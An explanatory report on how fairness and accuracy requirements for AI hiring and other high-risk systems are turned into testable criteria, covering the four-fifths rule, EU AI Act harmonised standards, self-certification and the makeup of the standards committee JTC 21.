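Another exception covers employers who have discouraged people from applying. If a job advertisement puts off most women, the few who apply anyway may be selected at the same rate as the men, and the ratio will show no disparity.

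The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring software, called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", an easy first check that should prompt employers to find out more. The agency warned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a procedure is lawful. It advised employers to ask software vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance, which courts often use.

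The ratio also answers only part of the legal question. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as the EEOC explained it in 2023, a case about adverse impact typically goes through three questions:

1. Does the procedure disproportionately exclude a group?
2. If it does, can the employer show that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity?
3. If the employer can, is there an alternative that would work about as well and exclude fewer people?

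A ratio of 0.53 would give group B's candidates strong evidence on the first question. The employer could still win by showing that the tool's scores reflect skills the job requires, but could then lose if the vendor had a comparably effective version with a smaller gap and did not use it. Intentional discrimination is a separate offence, so an employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman breaks the law whatever the ratio is.

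The rule's legal footing has weakened. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). In the office's view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The rescission would not bind other agencies.

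If the guidelines were rescinded, Title VII would remain in force, because only Congress can repeal a statute. The 0.8 threshold would also remain in many audit templates and software packages. Auditors could keep using it, but they would need a better reason than the guidelines.

### What counts as "qualified"

All the calculations above require knowing who is qualified, and employers rarely know this. A vendor has to use something on record instead, and the obvious choice is whether past managers hired people with similar applications.

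*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach brought this idea from measurement theory to the debate about fairness in automated systems. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), Jacobs and Wallach show that common fairness metrics often blur the difference between the quality itself and the number that stands in for it.

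Past hiring decisions show how much damage this can do. Suppose 40 of the 100 candidates in group B could do the job well, but managers have habitually turned down half of such people. If those decisions are the standard, only 20 candidates count as qualified, and the other 20 capable ones count as unqualified.

An auditor who relies on the records gets the same result as before: the tool recommends 16 of the 20 people in B whom the records treat as qualified, or 80 percent, as in group A. It also recommends 8 of the 80 whom the records treat as unqualified. If these 8 are spread evenly, 2 of them come from the 20 capable people whom managers would have passed over. The tool has then recommended 18 of the 40 capable people in B, or 45 percent, compared with 80 percent in A (assuming the records for A are sound). The auditor would conclude that the tool passes the equal-opportunity test, even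 though the actual rates differ by 35 percentage points.

Predictive equality and predictive parity are calculated from the same records, so they cannot reveal the problem either. Demographic parity does not depend on those records, so the impact ratio stays at 0.53 regardless of who is actually qualified. Based on the true figures, a flawless tool would recommend 50 people from A and 40 from B, a ratio of exactly 0.8.

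This is a good argument for demographic parity wherever past discrimination makes the records suspect. But the metric ignores qualifications, so a tool that picked candidates at random would satisfy it.

An auditor can look for evidence of validity instead of taking the records on trust. The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of study for hiring procedures:

- A *criterion-related* study compares scores with later performance in the job.
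- A *content* study checks whether the test resembles the work.
- A *construct* study checks whether the procedure measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well.

The comparison with later performance is the most direct, but it covers only people the employer hired, and supervisors' ratings may repeat the managers' prejudice. So an auditor might also ask trained assessors to reassess rejected applications against the written job requirements, without knowing each applicant's group. In the example, the tool rejected 76 people from group B. According to the records, 4 of them were qualified, but careful assessors would find about 22.

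The COMPAS dispute has the same weak point. Such tools typically count a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which share to compare, but both relied on arrest records.

### What published measures examine

*Measuring What Matters* is the broadest survey of how researchers turn ethical principles into measures. Rismani and colleagues searched the computing literature from January 2017 to August 2023, followed citations back to some earlier papers, and screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract. They kept 257 and extracted 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded the principle behind it, the part of the system it examines, the harm it relates to, and whether its source paper gives an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

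Fairness accounts for 46 percent of the measures, transparency for 21, privacy for 14 and trust for 11. Seven other principles, among them dignity and responsibility, share the remaining tenth or so. The parts of the system get equally uneven attention. Some measures cover more than one part, so these shares add up to more than 100 percent:

| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
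| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data and other input | 16.2% |

The few measures of the full system mostly concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assess the model or its output, as all four definitions in the hiring example do. A measure of the interaction would record how often the recruiter follows the tool's recommendations and whether that rate differs between groups A and B. Many existing measures of interaction are instead questionnaires about how much users trust a system.

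The researchers found no measures of technology-facilitated violence or of a system's broader effects on politics, culture or the economy. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. The researchers also found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. A gap in a model's scores is therefore a warning sign, but researchers have mostly assumed its connection to actual harm.

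Only 213 of the 791 measures, or 27 percent, came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Some criteria were hardly usable, such as the idea that a good explanation should be "stable", which didn't specify how much variation is too much. Many of the fairness criteria required exact parity, which real systems seldom reach, so practitioners rely on judgement or the four-fifths rule instead.

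The review covers academic papers but not the measures that companies use internally, and its search ended before most work on evaluating large language models appeared. One researcher did most of the coding, and matching a measure to a harm takes interpretation. These limits are unlikely to overturn the main finding, because the imbalance between the model and the full system is so large.

### The choices inside "appropriate accuracy"

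A requirement of accuracy needs the same decisions as one of fairness, even though accuracy sounds more technical. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) work out what a provider has to decide before anyone can apply this phrase. Their example is an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

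The provider first has to choose a metric. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. If 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8 percent accurate but detects no cases. An app that detects 19 of the 20 cases and raises 500 false alarms is 95 percent accurate but could save lives. The Act does not require this statistical definition. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task.

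Two more informative metrics are *recall*, the share of melanomas that the app finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. Equal opportunity compares recall between groups, and predictive parity compares precision. Improving one metric often worsens the other, so the provider has to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary visits to the dermatologist. Multiplying the number of missed cancers by some factor to reflect their gravity presupposes that a death and the efficient use of a clinic belong on the same scale, which some ethicists dispute.

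Combining the metrics can hide how the provider weighed them. The popular F1 score merges precision and recall into one number. An app with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall scores 0.72, and so does an app with 60 percent precision and 90 percent recall. Out of 100 melanomas, the first app misses 40 and the second misses 10. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, which at least lets an auditor see the provider's choice.

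The test data matter as much as the metric. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a good average may hide poor results for some of them. Developers often use *stratified sampling*, which gives the training and test data the same proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex and age. Doing this for many characteristics takes a very large dataset. Without one, the test data may have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but too few black women to show how well the app works for them.

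Even how the photographs are split into training and test sets can change the result. If one patient's photographs appear in both sets, the test no longer measures how the app performs on new patients. Keeping each patient's photographs in one set avoids this, but makes it harder to balance the sets in other respects, such as the camera used.

Finally, the provider has to decide how much error is acceptable. If it compares the app with dermatologists, it has to choose which ones, because an app could match the average dermatologist and fall short of the best. The acceptable level of error also depends on the app's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the app has to outperform dermatologists if a hospital uses it in place of a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, lower accuracy may be enough.

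The Act requires providers to list their metrics, explain why these are appropriate, and report accuracy for the groups of people concerned. It does not prescribe which metrics to use or what values they must reach. An auditor can therefore fail a provider for giving no justification, but will find it harder to fail one for giving a weak justification.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk systems vary so much. This is convincing for a single number that covers skin cancer, exams and border control, but less so for a threshold limited to one narrow use. The four-fifths rule, for example, covers only employment decisions. It has been useful to American agencies for decades because it gives them a fixed threshold for starting an inquiry and leaves the verdict to later evidence.

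### What a criterion has to contain

The requirement that "the tool shall give both groups equal opportunity" specifies a metric, but two competent auditors could still reach opposite verdicts on the hiring tool. One might use past hiring decisions where the other uses fresh assessments, or count the tool's recommendations where the other counts the recruiter's invitations. To rule out such disagreement, a criterion has to settle at least the points in the following table, which is filled in for the hiring tool.

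| Point to settle | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves on the form |
| Decision that counts | The tool's recommendation, before the recruiter sees it |
| Cases covered | All applications for office jobs from January to December |
| Meaning of "qualified" | Two assessors who do not know the applicant's group find that the application meets the written job requirements |
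| Metric | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends |
| Threshold | The two groups' shares differ by at most 5 percentage points |
| Evidence | The employer's full log, and a random sample of applications for the assessors |
| Treatment of doubt | The vendor has to show that the gap is within the limit |

New York City's rules for hiring audits leave out the threshold. Rules about how to handle uncertainty are even easier to overlook, and they can decide the outcome. In the worked case, the tool found exactly 80 percent of the qualified candidates in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. But group B had only 20 qualified candidates, and with samples this small, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 21 percentage points either way. The true gap could be well over 5 points in either direction. Because the data can't settle whether the tool is within the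 limit, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The tool fails if the vendor has to prove that it is within the limit, but passes if the auditor has to prove that it is outside.

Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 500 qualified candidates from each group. In group B, where one applicant in five is qualified, that means about 2,500 applications, more than many employers will receive in a year. When numbers are small, the Uniform Guidelines say that agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from other places where employers used the same procedure in similar circumstances. A criterion can allow this too, if it states how similar the other employers' jobs and applicants have to be.

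## What do official standards for AI require?

Official standards bodies could settle many of these points, so that each vendor and auditor wouldn't have to write criteria from scratch. The European Union has chosen this approach for its AI Act. The standards cover high-risk systems, including the hiring tool. Under the Act, the vendor is the *provider* (the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name) and the employer is the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it).

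### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

The Act follows the model of European product-safety law. The European Ombudsman explains that, since 1985, EU legislators have limited such laws to "essential requirements" and relied on standards for the technical detail. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested to supply that detail. Turning a legal duty into a technical criterion takes seven steps, and so far one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed them all.

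1. *Essential requirement.* The law states a result and leaves the means open. Article 10, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but names no metric. Article 17 adds a duty to run a quality management system.
2. *Request.* In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.
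3. *Drafting.* A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, writes the text, and keeps its working drafts confidential. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers.
4. *Public enquiry.* National standards bodies circulate the draft, then vote and send comments. For EN 18286 this lasted from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone in a member country may comment, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, points out.
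5. *Formal vote.* The national bodies vote on the revised text. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026.
6. *Citation.* The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it did with EN 18286 on 14 October 2026.
7. *Presumption of conformity.* Authorities must now presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

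The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. This helps a vendor that has too little data, as with group B, to show whether its tool is within the limit.

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may interpret the Act for itself, but then it gets no presumption of conformity. The draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry also requires such a provider to justify its own measures and document evidence that they meet each requirement. Most companies will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard.

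### Where the standards stand

The Commission set an April 2025 deadline for the standards, then extended it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. Partly for this reason, legislators amended the Act in 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

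*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches the main standards to the articles of the Act. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Public enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
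| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

A vendor who follows EN 18286 today therefore gains a presumption only for Article 17. An authority could still question the vendor's training data or the tool's accuracy once the duties on data and accuracy apply. The drafts also depend on one another. The dataset standard, for example, refers to the bias standard for part of its content, so a vendor who wants the presumption for Article 10 will need to follow both.

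CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to catch up. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), one of them allows a draft to be published without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Nannini and colleagues report that this measure applies to six of the most delayed drafts. It saves months, but the national bodies cannot vote on changes that the committee makes in response to comments.

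### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system, which is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The standard therefore applies to the vendor's organisation, and affects the hiring tool only through what the organisation does. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), suggests a broader scope with the sentence "This standard changes everything."

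CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also counts customers' expectations. An employer may be delighted with a screening tool that halves the recruiter's workload, but the draft would not count that towards the tool's quality.

The provider first has to list the legal requirements that apply to each of its systems and translate them into software requirements. The software requirements must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable, and consistent with one another. To keep them consistent, the provider has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness or allow enough tolerance for the definitions to be compatible.

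For testing, the provider must write plans that suit the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, and that others can reproduce. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. For the hiring tool, the plan could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and describe the job applications on which the vendor will calculate it. The vendor has to finish validating the tool before selling it, but decides how often to repeat the validation afterwards.

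Other clauses require the provider to monitor its systems after launch, report serious incidents to the authorities, control changes, and keep a record that links each version of the software to its documentation. If an auditor found that the impact ratio dropped in June, this record would show whether the provider had released an update in May.

The draft is weaker on consultation. The provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, both during design and during validation. One example describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" when developing a recruitment system, but examples in a standard are not binding, so an auditor could not fail the provider for never having consulted jobseekers.

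An auditor could fail the vendor for having no test plan, a plan without acceptance limits, or missing records. But if the vendor's plan set the minimum impact ratio at 0.7 and the tool scored 0.75, these clauses set no minimum of their own that the auditor could use to object.

### The draft bias standard

The draft standard prEN 18283 is more specific about fairness. As Napolitano describes it, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting with the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. It then chooses a metric for each risk and justifies the choice. Before testing, it sets the tolerance, which is the largest error it will accept. The provider records all of this in a *bias profile*, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

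A bias profile for the hiring tool might contain the following entries, invented here for illustration.

| Group at risk | Risk | Metric and reason for it | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | The tool overlooks qualified women | Share of qualified applicants recommended, because assessors can check who is qualified | Gap of at most 5 percentage points |
| Applicants over 40 | Past managers preferred younger people | Impact ratio, because the hiring records are unreliable | At least 0.8 |
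| Disabled applicants | The tool marks down gaps in employment | Change in score when a tester removes the gap from the same CV, because few applicants disclose a disability | At most 2 points out of 100 |

With such a profile, an auditor would have most of what is needed for a testable criterion. The auditor could also challenge the vendor's reasons, for instance by asking why it trusts assessors to judge women's applications but not those of older people.

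Employers seldom know an applicant's religion or sexual orientation, so a vendor can hardly compare selection rates across these groups. The Act allows providers to process such sensitive data to correct bias, under strict conditions. The companion standard on datasets is supposed to deal with this, but Nannini and colleagues found that significant parts of it, particularly on sensitive data, were still unfinished in early 2026.

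The draft requires tests to show that a system is acceptable, so the provider cannot presume that it is until somebody proves otherwise. Suppose the vendor tests 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, and the tool recommends 80 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women. The measured gap of 3 points is within the tolerance of 5. But the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points, so the true gap could be as large as 8, and the test has not shown that the tool is acceptable. To pass with the same measured gap, the vendor would need to test about 3,200 qualified applicants of each sex.

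A vendor could also pass by setting the tolerance at 10 points from the start. Fixing the tolerance before testing prevents a vendor from changing it after a bad result, but developers test their software for months before the official test and have a fair idea of how it will do. An auditor can compare the date on the bias profile with the date of the test, but will find it much harder to establish what the team already knew when it wrote the profile.

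The draft requires testing of a system's data and output, but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. The hiring vendor must therefore examine the past applications the tool learned from and the recommendations it makes, but need not find out whom the recruiter contacts. The tool could pass every mandatory test even if most of the women it recommends appear on later pages that the recruiter rarely opens.

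The official summary of the scope also gives companies some say in what counts as bias. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the standard includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. This wording does not exempt other bias, and discrimination law applies whatever a company wants. Still, if the specification calls for uninterrupted careers, a vendor could argue that lower scores for people who took time off for their children are part of the design.

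### Why providers set their own thresholds

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the established standard for managing the risks of medical devices, contains almost the same sentence, so the draft carries over a customary approach from product safety.

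The standards don't set a uniform threshold, partly because they are *horizontal*, meaning that they apply to all high-risk AI systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argued that these systems vary too much for one threshold to suit them all.

The other reason is that a committee of technical experts has no obvious way to derive the numbers. Standards for machinery can base the minimum distance between a blade and an opening in the casing on the length of people's arms, but no such measurement determines how many qualified women a hiring tool may overlook. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's research service found that no earlier product standards under this legal model had to put fundamental rights into practice.

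Procedural rules remain usable when the technology changes, and a small vendor can apply them in proportion to its means. They also let a provider take local conditions into account. For example, a tolerance of 5 points is reasonable for a tool that screens thousands of people, but nobody could verify it for a system that assesses 200 people a year. Providers may also think more carefully about a limit if they have to justify it than if they can copy it.

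Smith notes that a harmonised standard must not let the provider make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing freely from a list of controls. A tolerance with a written justification is arguably not arbitrary, but the justification is a safeguard only if someone competent reads it and can reject it.

The main objection is that the organisation under audit writes part of its own test. Suppose two vendors sell identical tools with a gap of 7 points and have enough data to measure it precisely. The vendor that set a tolerance of 5 points has to spend money improving its tool, while the one that set a tolerance of 10 can go ahead with the sale. Both followed the procedure if they justified their figures, but the stricter vendor is worse off.

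Napolitano adds that outsiders cannot see these choices. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and applicants have no right to know in advance which definition of fairness the vendor chose or how much error it considers acceptable. Discrimination then comes to light only if someone looks for it. She gives the example of job advertisements on Facebook. In France, the campaign group Global Witness found that women made up 93 percent of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6 percent of those who saw one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithm is designed to reach the people most interested in what is advertised. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France nevertheless found the practice discriminatory. A company that shared Meta's view could use the same argument in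 a bias profile to justify its metric, without the knowledge of the people who were not shown the mechanic's job.

A regulator could set a threshold for hiring alone, so the variety of high-risk systems is not enough reason to leave thresholds to providers.

### Which systems providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit, education and welfare, the provider does this itself, under a procedure called internal control, and no outside auditor has to examine the system before it is used. The authorities can demand the documentation later.

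Some systems need an outside check by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. Medical devices and other products with their own safety laws go through the assessments that those laws prescribe. Among the listed uses, biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the main ones that can require outside assessment. Article 43 of the Act lets their providers choose internal control instead if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Once JTC 21 has completed its standards, fewer biometric systems may need outside assessment.

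Napolitano points out that providers can even declare a system on the list not high-risk. This exemption is meant for minor uses, such as software that only reformats CVs. The vendor of a tool that scores applicants could hardly use it, because the Act always counts a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

### A self-certified emotion recogniser

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-assessment on their own system, which recognises emotions from faces. It is part of an art installation called RIOT, in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. Because there were no harmonised standards, they used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed two of these, reliability and fairness.

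The researchers first rebuilt the installation's original model, which sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. An assessor reading only the documentation would have seen little beyond this figure. Technical tests showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was about 27 percent, which means it gave nearly the same probability to each of the four emotions. The researchers concluded that nobody should depend on such a model, even though its accuracy had looked tolerable. They also found no information on the age, sex or race of the people in the photographs, so nobody could have tested the model for fairness.

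The team then built a larger model, added photographs and used software to estimate each person's demographic group. The new model reached 68 percent accuracy, above the minimum of 60 percent, and its average confidence rose to 79 percent. The paper counts the higher confidence as an improvement, and it largely is, but the model is overconfident because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 11 percentage points. Someone who relied on its stated probabilities would trust it too much.

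The results by group were less even:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| Caucasian | almost 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 70 or over | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues judged the gaps by sex and race acceptable, without saying how large a gap would be too large, and concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both. They left the result for older people as a known limitation because they could not find more photographs and older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that this limitation would have to be resolved before the system could be certified for other uses.

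This is defensible for an art installation, where the worst consequence of a mistake is probably that the film develops strangely. It also shows how much a self-assessor decides. The 60 percent minimum applied to the average over all faces, and the paper does not explain why it was 60. If the same minimum had applied to every age group, the system would have failed by 14 points. The researchers published their figures and had no product to sell, so a vendor with a delivery date might be more lenient.

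The team credits the catalogue with prompting changes that improved the system. This is a single case in which the developers assessed their own system, so it cannot show how often self-assessment goes wrong. Passing the catalogue also has no legal effect under the Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

### What an auditor can conclude from NIST's framework and the ISO standards

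Companies outside the scope of the AI Act, and many within it, refer to three other documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in 2023. It groups risk management tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework does not set how much risk an organisation may tolerate.

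ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and have its management review the results. An annex lists controls. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving out the others. Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an outside body can certify an organisation against. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for those certification bodies.

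| Document | What it applies to | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | An organisation's handling of AI risk | How far the organisation follows the guidance, without a pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Whether the management system meets the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that certifies the organisation | Whether that body is fit to issue certificates |

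None of these conclusions is about how a particular AI system behaves, so a start-up with no written procedures might sell a fairer tool than a certified vendor. Suppose the hiring vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The vendor promises fair treatment in its policy and lists bias against women in its risk assessment. Management decides to accept any impact ratio above 0.7. Every three months an engineer runs the test, gets 0.75 and files a report, which management reviews. The certifier interviews staff, looks at a sample of the reports and finds that the vendor follows its procedures. The certificate is correct, even though the tool forwards women at only three-quarters the rate of men.

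A certificate can also cover less than a customer assumes. It applies only to a stated scope, which might include the department that runs the vendor's chatbot but not the one that builds its hiring tool. Certifiers typically return once a year, but the vendor may update its model every week.

The Commission did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. Nannini and colleagues read ISO/IEC 42001 as managing risks to the organisation, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and EN 18286 as managing risks to people outside it. This slightly overstates the difference, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals and society. But the organisation can weigh those consequences against its own objectives, and the result has no legal force.

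A certified management system still helps an auditor, who can expect to find test reports, a responsible manager and a record of past complaints. EN 18286 should give the auditor more, because its draft requires acceptance limits and test results for every system it covers.

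## Who decides what a standard says?

JTC 21, the committee that drafts the European AI standards, does not publish a list of its members. Its task is formally technical, but its drafts let the vendor of a hiring tool decide how often the tool may overlook qualified women. Leaving that decision to the vendor is a choice about how to weigh the vendor's costs against the applicants' chances. Critics object that a private committee has no mandate to make such choices. The committee's defenders reply that outsiders could not write a standard that works.

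### Why industry writes the drafts

People who build hiring software know what a test can measure. A lawyer drafting a standard alone might choose a limit that sounds strict and fair but is impractical to test, such as a gap of at most 1 percentage point between the rates at which a tool recommends qualified men and qualified women. If the tool recommends about 80 percent of qualified applicants, the vendor would have to test it on roughly 12,000 from each group just to bring the margin of error down to 1 point, and few employers will ever have that many.

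The European Commission made a similar argument in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise and that private companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Uptake matters because companies can ignore a harmonised standard they find unworkable.

Large companies also have the staff to work on standards. David Filip of Huawei's research centre in Ireland pointed out that few other organisations can pay people to do this full-time. He was one of seven people with experience of writing standards whom Galvagna (2023) interviewed for *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

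Those who know most about a product often have money at stake in what its standard says. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, told Galvagna about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may become. ANEC had collected evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the customary temperatures were unsafe, but the industry representatives preferred to write those temperatures into the standard. Giovannini believes they did so because thicker or different materials would have cost more. Manufacturers know best what insulation costs, but they know less about burns than the hospitals do.

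### What the critics object to

Bram Vranken, a researcher at the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, calls it "deeply problematic" that the European Commission has delegated public policy on AI to a private body. In the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), he argues that the EU is for the first time using standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

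The people most affected by a standard are also largely absent when it is drafted. Giovannini described a European standard for lifts whose drafters came mainly from the five dominant manufacturers. They set the colour contrast of the button panels too low for visually impaired people. The official review caught the mistake and the Commission refused to cite the standard, but only after the drafting had finished.

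Consumer groups and trade unions can speak in the committees of CEN and CENELEC, but only the national standards bodies vote. Campaigners can try to influence their national body instead, but many will struggle to find out whom to ask. In a survey published in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation. The problem extends beyond Europe. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes participation in AI standard-setting as skewed and names civil-society groups and small firms among those affected.

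### Who sits on JTC 21

In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 of the members and sorted them by interest. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Academics made up 16 percent of the members identified, and civil society 9 percent. The group also found that corporate representatives made up between 50 and 58 percent of the national AI committees of France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

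In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority and attributed this to the technical nature of standards. It added that far more experts in law and fundamental rights were taking part than in other work on product safety. It also said that more than 200 experts had registered, so the campaigners had found fewer than three quarters of them.

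A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 people eligible had answered in spring 2025, and that the organisers could not guarantee that the sample was representative. If 74 of the 146, a bare majority, came from outside industry, the true share of all 195 could be anywhere from 38 percent, if all 49 people who didn't answer worked for companies, to 63 percent, if none of them did.

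The two counts may also differ in how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as corporate, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had done so, the corporate share would fall from 55 to 38 percent with no change in membership. Settling this would require knowing who pays each consultant, and that information is not public.

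Headcounts are a poor guide to influence, because a company that sends four full-time employees can follow every draft, whereas a volunteer may miss the meeting where the committee settles a clause. But the national bodies can reject what the experts write, as they did with EN 18286, the standard on quality management. At public enquiry, it fell short of the required approval by both number of countries and weighted population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The committee had to revise the text before it could pass the formal vote.

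### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so she could examine how the Commission supervises CEN and CENELEC but could not discipline the two organisations, which are private.

The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That statement was hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that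 the Commission must monitor such work in detail. In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them.

In its answer of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process and assess the results, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that covers, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fit together.

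The Commission defended the secrecy. A code of conduct forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal who else took part or who those people work for. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission said it did not know their employers either. It argued that a draft is not yet law, and that publishing the working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

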